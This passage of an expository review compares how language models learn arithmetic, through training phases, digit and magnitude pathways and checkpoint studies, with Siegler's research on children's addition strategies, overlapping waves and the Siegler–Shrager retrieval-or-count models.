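In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a somewhat larger network, an 86-million-parameter GPT-2, to write out its working. They started from random parameters and used 90,000 worked examples in Indonesian, covering all four operations on numbers of up to three digits. The examples use GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right and corrects earlier digits when a carry appears.

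The network learned in three phases. In the first, it mostly learned the language of the examples. In the second, its accuracy rose from under 10% to about 60%, and in the third it improved more slowly to over 80%. The network had learned to follow the procedure before its accuracy rose. When the researchers blocked attention to an earlier step that the current one depends on, the predictions worsened more than when they blocked attention to an irrelevant step. Most of the network's early mistakes were in the small sums within the steps.

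A model that writes out its working still does each small sum in a single step. Between training steps 3,000 and 12,500, probes became better at reading the correct digit from the late layers, just before the network wrote it. Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this change to a pupil moving from following a procedure to doing mental arithmetic.

The evidence doesn't fully support the comparison. The procedure breaks a long addition into sums of two digits but doesn't specify how to add the two digits, so the network had to do that in one forward pass from the beginning. The results show that it learned the order of the steps before the small sums, but not that remembered answers replaced a procedure it had used for those sums.

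### From small networks to pretrained models

Grokking may be rare when language models learn arithmetic. The modular addition network saw the same few thousand sums 40,000 times, so it could memorise them and then had a long time to replace what it had memorised. A language model is trained on much more varied text, with far less repetition. When Nanda and colleagues trained their network on enough different sums, the delay disappeared, and the losses on training and unseen sums fell together. The losses still fell sharply, so a lack of grokking wouldn't by itself mean that a skill appears gradually.

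The random competition between circles probably doesn't occur in pretrained models either. For a prime modulus such as 113, no frequency has an advantage in principle, so the initial parameters can determine which ones the model learns. In pretrained models, decimal notation favours periods of 2, 5 and 10. Modular addition also has no equivalent of rough size, since 112 and 0 are neighbours, so it can't show how a model learns to balance size against last digits.

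There is better evidence for the order in which digits become reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that models with 20 million and 100 million parameters learned higher digits before lower ones, as did the pretrained Pythia-1B when fine-tuned on the same sums. But fine-tuning on a million sums differs greatly from training on ordinary text, where sums are occasional and small and round numbers are more common. Pretrained embeddings also contain usable last digits before fine-tuning, unlike random embeddings.

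The two loss measures could be the most useful thing to apply to pretrained models. Nanda and colleagues warn that their measures are specific to one task and that larger models contain many more circuits. But for addition in pretrained models, researchers already know which periods to look for and don't have to take them from the finished model. They could filter the logits of each Pythia or OLMo checkpoint as Zhou and colleagues did in GPT-2-XL, keeping only the short periods and then only the long ones. Comparing the two losses on a fixed set of sums would show whether the last-digit and size pathways grew together or at different times, including at checkpoints where the model still gets nearly every answer wrong.

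## Children's arithmetic strategies as a comparison

The psychologist Robert Siegler found that a child learning to add uses several strategies during the same period, and that the frequency of each changes gradually. Researchers could look for a similar shift between pathways in the checkpoints of language models such as Pythia or OLMo, but the comparison is limited because a child's strategies differ from a model's pathways.

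A child can solve 4+7 in at least four ways:

| Strategy | How it works for 4+7 |
|---|---|
| Counting all | Count out 4, count out 7, then count everything from 1 to 11 |
| Counting on from the larger number | Start at 7 and count 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| Decomposition | Add 4+6 to get 10, then add 1 |
| Retrieval | Remember that the answer is 11 |

### Five approaches behind one average

In the 1970s and 1980s, many psychologists believed that first and second graders always added by counting up from the larger number. If so, the time a child takes should increase linearly with the smaller number, since that is how many counts the child makes. Average times in Europe and North America fit this prediction.

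In a 1987 study called *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*, Siegler timed young children on simple additions and asked them how they had solved each one. Averaged over all trials, the times again rose in a straight line with the smaller of the two numbers, but the children reported counting on from the larger number in only 36% of trials. They described five approaches in all, and most children described at least three (results summarised in Siegler, 1988, *Transitions in Strategy Choices*).

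Siegler then split the solution times by the strategy the child reported, and the results supported the children's reports. When children said they had counted on from the larger number, the size of the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times. It explained less than 40% for each of the other strategies.

Average solution times can mislead. Suppose a child retrieves the answer in half of all trials and counts on in the other half. Retrieval takes 1 second, and counting on takes 1 second plus 1 second per count. The average is then 1.5 seconds for 6+1, 2 seconds for 6+2 and 2.5 seconds for 6+3. These averages fall on a straight line, as they would if the child always counted and took half a second per count. But the child solves 6+3 in either 1 second by retrieval or 4 seconds by counting.

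Averaging across strategies can also hide a regularity within each one. Psychologists often find that solution times fall as a power of the amount of practice. In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) had people practise made-up arithmetic until they could answer from memory, which took about 60 repetitions of each problem. Their overall solution times didn't follow this power law, but the times for calculated answers and for remembered answers did when taken separately.

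### Overlapping waves

In 1996, Siegler proposed the overlapping-waves model, in which children use several strategies at any one age, rely more on the advanced ones as they gain experience, and also discover new ones (summarised in Macmillan's textbook figure *The overlapping-waves model*). If we plot the frequency of each strategy against age, the curves rise and fall like overlapping waves. Before this, psychologists had often described development as a staircase, in which children use one strategy until they replace it with a better one.

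Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, reports that a first grader may solve the same problem on different occasions by counting from one, counting on from the larger number or recalling the answer. Children also keep using slower and less accurate strategies for years after they learn better ones. When one teacher in his research told pupils not to count on their fingers, they continued to do so with their hands hidden.

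Older children can use more strategies than younger ones. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third and fifth graders used nine strategies on sums such as 34+68, and that individual fifth graders used more of them than third graders did. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, 80% of the older children and 44% of the younger ones reported retrieving an answer at least once, while 68% of the older children and 86% of the younger ones reported counting at least once. These percentages don't measure how often the children used each strategy.

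Comparing age groups can't show how an individual child changes. Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, followed 207 Swiss children from age 4½ to 7½ and filmed them twice a year as they added. The children typically began by showing both numbers on their fingers and counting them all. Many then counted through both numbers in one continuous sequence, an intermediate strategy associated with poor performance. Later, the children typically kept one number in mind and counted the other on their fingers.

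The exact frequencies are hard to compare over time because only children who solved at least eight of the ten easiest sums went on to a harder set, so the problems changed as a child improved. Researchers face the same difficulty when they test each model checkpoint only on sums it gets right. They also can't distinguish silent counting from retrieval in the films, and psychologists still disagree about whether adults remember the answer to 4+3 or count very quickly.

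To observe how children discover a new strategy, Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave nine children aged 4 and 5 seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. None had shown any sign of counting on from the larger number beforehand, and seven discovered this strategy during the study. Introducing problems such as 24+3, which are tedious to count from one, raised the share of counting trials in which children used the new strategy from 15% to 65% within two sessions. The children kept using it when ordinary problems returned.

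The researchers heard some of these children start from the larger number, but just afterward the children said they had counted from one. People can misdescribe their own method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it wrote that it had carried a 1. The 1987 study is convincing because the solution times supported the children's reports.

### Retrieve if confident, otherwise count

Siegler and Jeff Shrager published a computer model in 1984 that explains how a child might choose between remembering and counting. The model links each problem to several possible answers, both right and wrong, with different strengths. If s(a) is the strength of answer a, the chance that an attempt at retrieval produces it is

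$$P(a) = \frac{s(a)}{\sum_b s(b)}$$

The model gives a retrieved answer only if the answer's strength exceeds a threshold called the confidence criterion. Otherwise it can retry retrieval, up to a limit, before it switches to counting. In Siegler's more general 1988 version, counting competes with retrieval from the start, and the model favours strategies that have been fast and accurate.

In Siegler's example, the strengths of the answers to 2+1 add up to 1.00, and the answer 3 has a strength of 0.80, so an attempt at retrieval produces 3 in 80% of cases. For 3+5, the strength is spread over several answers. If none exceeds the criterion, the model has to count.

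Each time the model answers a problem, the link between the problem and that answer grows stronger, whether or not the answer is right. Accurate counting therefore strengthens the right answer until the model can retrieve it, so a model that counts more accurately switches to retrieval sooner. A related model of multiplication got 8 of its first 10 answers to 8×9 wrong, but was right 99% of the time by the end of learning, because its slower strategies had produced 72 more often than any other number.

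Gradual learning can still produce a jump on a single problem. Suppose the criterion is fixed at 0.5, the strengths sum to 1, and the strength of 8 as the answer to 3+5 grows from 0.49 to 0.51. The model then goes from never giving a retrieved 8 to giving it in about half its attempts. As with pathway weights, an average over many problems would hide such jumps.

How often a child counts also depends on the criterion. Siegler called one group of first graders perfectionists. They were as accurate as the good students and did equally well on achievement tests, but they retrieved answers only for the easiest problems and otherwise preferred to count. He attributes this to a higher criterion rather than weaker knowledge, so we can't infer how well a child remembers a sum from how often the child counts.

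### The Small Math Model

Shrager later returned to the idea with a neural network, described in *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025). The network includes parts borrowed from language models, such as learned embeddings for the numbers and a simple form of attention that depends on the operation. It takes only the numbers 1 to 5 as inputs and performs only two operations, adding and counting up.

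The researchers gave the network two ways to add, recall and finger-counting, along with a rule for choosing between them. It measures its confidence from the entropy of its output probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability. Four equally likely answers give 2 bits, while one answer at 97% and three at 1% give about 0.24 bits. If the network isn't confident enough about a sum, it can count on its "fingers" step by step and then train on the result. It has to learn to count first, and when it is unsure of the next number in a count, the program tells it.

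Early in training, the network spread its probability for 3+4 over several wrong answers. Some repeated one of the inputs (3 or 4), some continued the count (5), and others came from miscounting (6, 8 or 9). After 50,000 training cycles, 7 had almost all the probability. Finger-counting became more common while accuracy was rising quickly, then gradually disappeared as recall improved. When the researchers introduced addition before the network could count well, the two skills interfered with each other, but the network soon recovered.

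The result shows that Siegler and Shrager's theory can work in a neural network that learns its own associations. It is weaker evidence that such waves arise by themselves, because the researchers supplied both strategies and the rule for switching between them. That rule makes finger-counting unnecessary once the network recalls answers confidently. The network also dropped finger-counting completely, whereas children often keep their older strategies. There are only 25 possible additions, so the network could memorise the answers, and Rahman and Shrager don't report a test on sums left out of training.

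They also didn't trace how the network computes a recalled answer. Its finger-counting takes several passes because each count becomes the input for the next. A language model that answers 36+59 in a single forward pass can't fall back on extra passes, and it runs the same number of layers however uncertain it is.

### Choosing a strategy and combining pathways

A child usually applies one strategy to a problem, and each strategy can produce a complete answer. The pathways in a language model each supply part of the answer, so the model has to use them together.

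Suppose one method finds only the last digit of 36+59 and chooses evenly among the 20 numbers from 5 to 195 that end in 5. Another finds only the rough size and chooses evenly among the nine numbers from 88 to 96. If $P_k(x)$ is the probability that method k gives x, and $f_k$ is how often the learner chooses that method, the overall probability of x is

$$P(x) = \sum_k f_k P_k(x)$$

A learner who used each method half the time would answer 95 in only about 8% of trials. If a model instead adds the two methods' logits, it multiplies their probabilities:

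$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_k P_k(x)$$

Z rescales the results so they add up to 1. Only 95 is on both lists, so the model always gives the right answer.

The frequency of a child's strategy and the weight of a model's pathway are different quantities. A child might go from counting in 80% of trials to counting in 20% just by choosing differently, without getting better at counting or remembering, whereas a pathway's weight can change only if at least one pathway's contribution to the logits changes.

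Removing one of a child's strategies also has a different effect from removing part of the model's computation. If a child who solves half of the problems by counting could no longer count, the problems solved from memory would be unaffected. In Haiku, suppressing the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 made the answer to 36+59 less precise, because the last-digit and size pathways both contribute to the same answer.

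This contrast has exceptions on both sides. *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic* describes children who could switch between rounding up and rounding down while estimating the answer to one problem. They took about 12.7 seconds when they switched and 11.6 when they didn't. These children still used one strategy at a time. A closer parallel comes from children who wrongly answer 12 to 3+4+5=__+5. Some say they added the first three numbers, while their gestures suggest that the two sides should be equal. Language models sometimes use different circuits for similar tasks, as GPT-2 small does with "17YY is smaller than 17".

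In Siegler and Shrager's model, retrieval, in which several answers compete at once, is probably the closest counterpart to a language model's forward pass. But their model stores a strength for each whole answer, so it has no separate pathways for an answer's last digit and its size.

Measuring the pathways' weights on individual sums could show whether a language model relies on one pathway for each sum or combines them. Suppose the last-digit pathway has an average weight of 50%. If its weight is near 0% on half of the sums and near 100% on the others, the model is behaving more like a child who chooses one strategy for each problem. If its weight is near 50% on every sum, the model is combining the pathways.

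### Testing overlapping waves on checkpoints

Overlapping waves theory makes several predictions that researchers could adapt to pathways in language models, including one about variety. According to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, children who come up with several strategies, even wrong ones, often learn more than those who come up with only one or two correct ones.

| Prediction | Possible test on checkpoints | Evidence so far |
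|---|---|---|
| Several approaches coexist | Measure each pathway's contribution to the same sums | Many heuristics coexist in Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, but earlier checkpoints remain untested |
| Their shares shift gradually | Plot pathway weights for individual sums | Found for memorisation and a general method in a small network, but untested for size and last digits in pretrained models |
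| Older approaches persist | Check whether early contributions fall to zero | Mixed, since many of Pythia's heuristic neurons last, but the small network discarded its memorised answers |
| The mix depends on the problem | Compare weights on easy and hard sums | No published test across checkpoints found |
| Early variety helps later learning | Compare models trained from different random parameters | No published test found |

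For the last test, researchers would need to compare models that are equally accurate at the early checkpoint. Otherwise the models with more pathways might simply be further along in learning to add.

The small transformer that learned to compare numbers became less accurate for a time, which is compatible with overlapping waves theory. Krenger and colleagues link an intermediate strategy to poor performance, and suggest that children may gain a new understanding of numbers before they can use it well.

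The spacing of checkpoints matters too. The children given 24+3 changed their counting within two sessions, and a study that tested them twice a year would have missed how quickly they changed. Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model by taking an early checkpoint, training it further on sums that its size pathway can't solve alone, and saving a copy every few steps.
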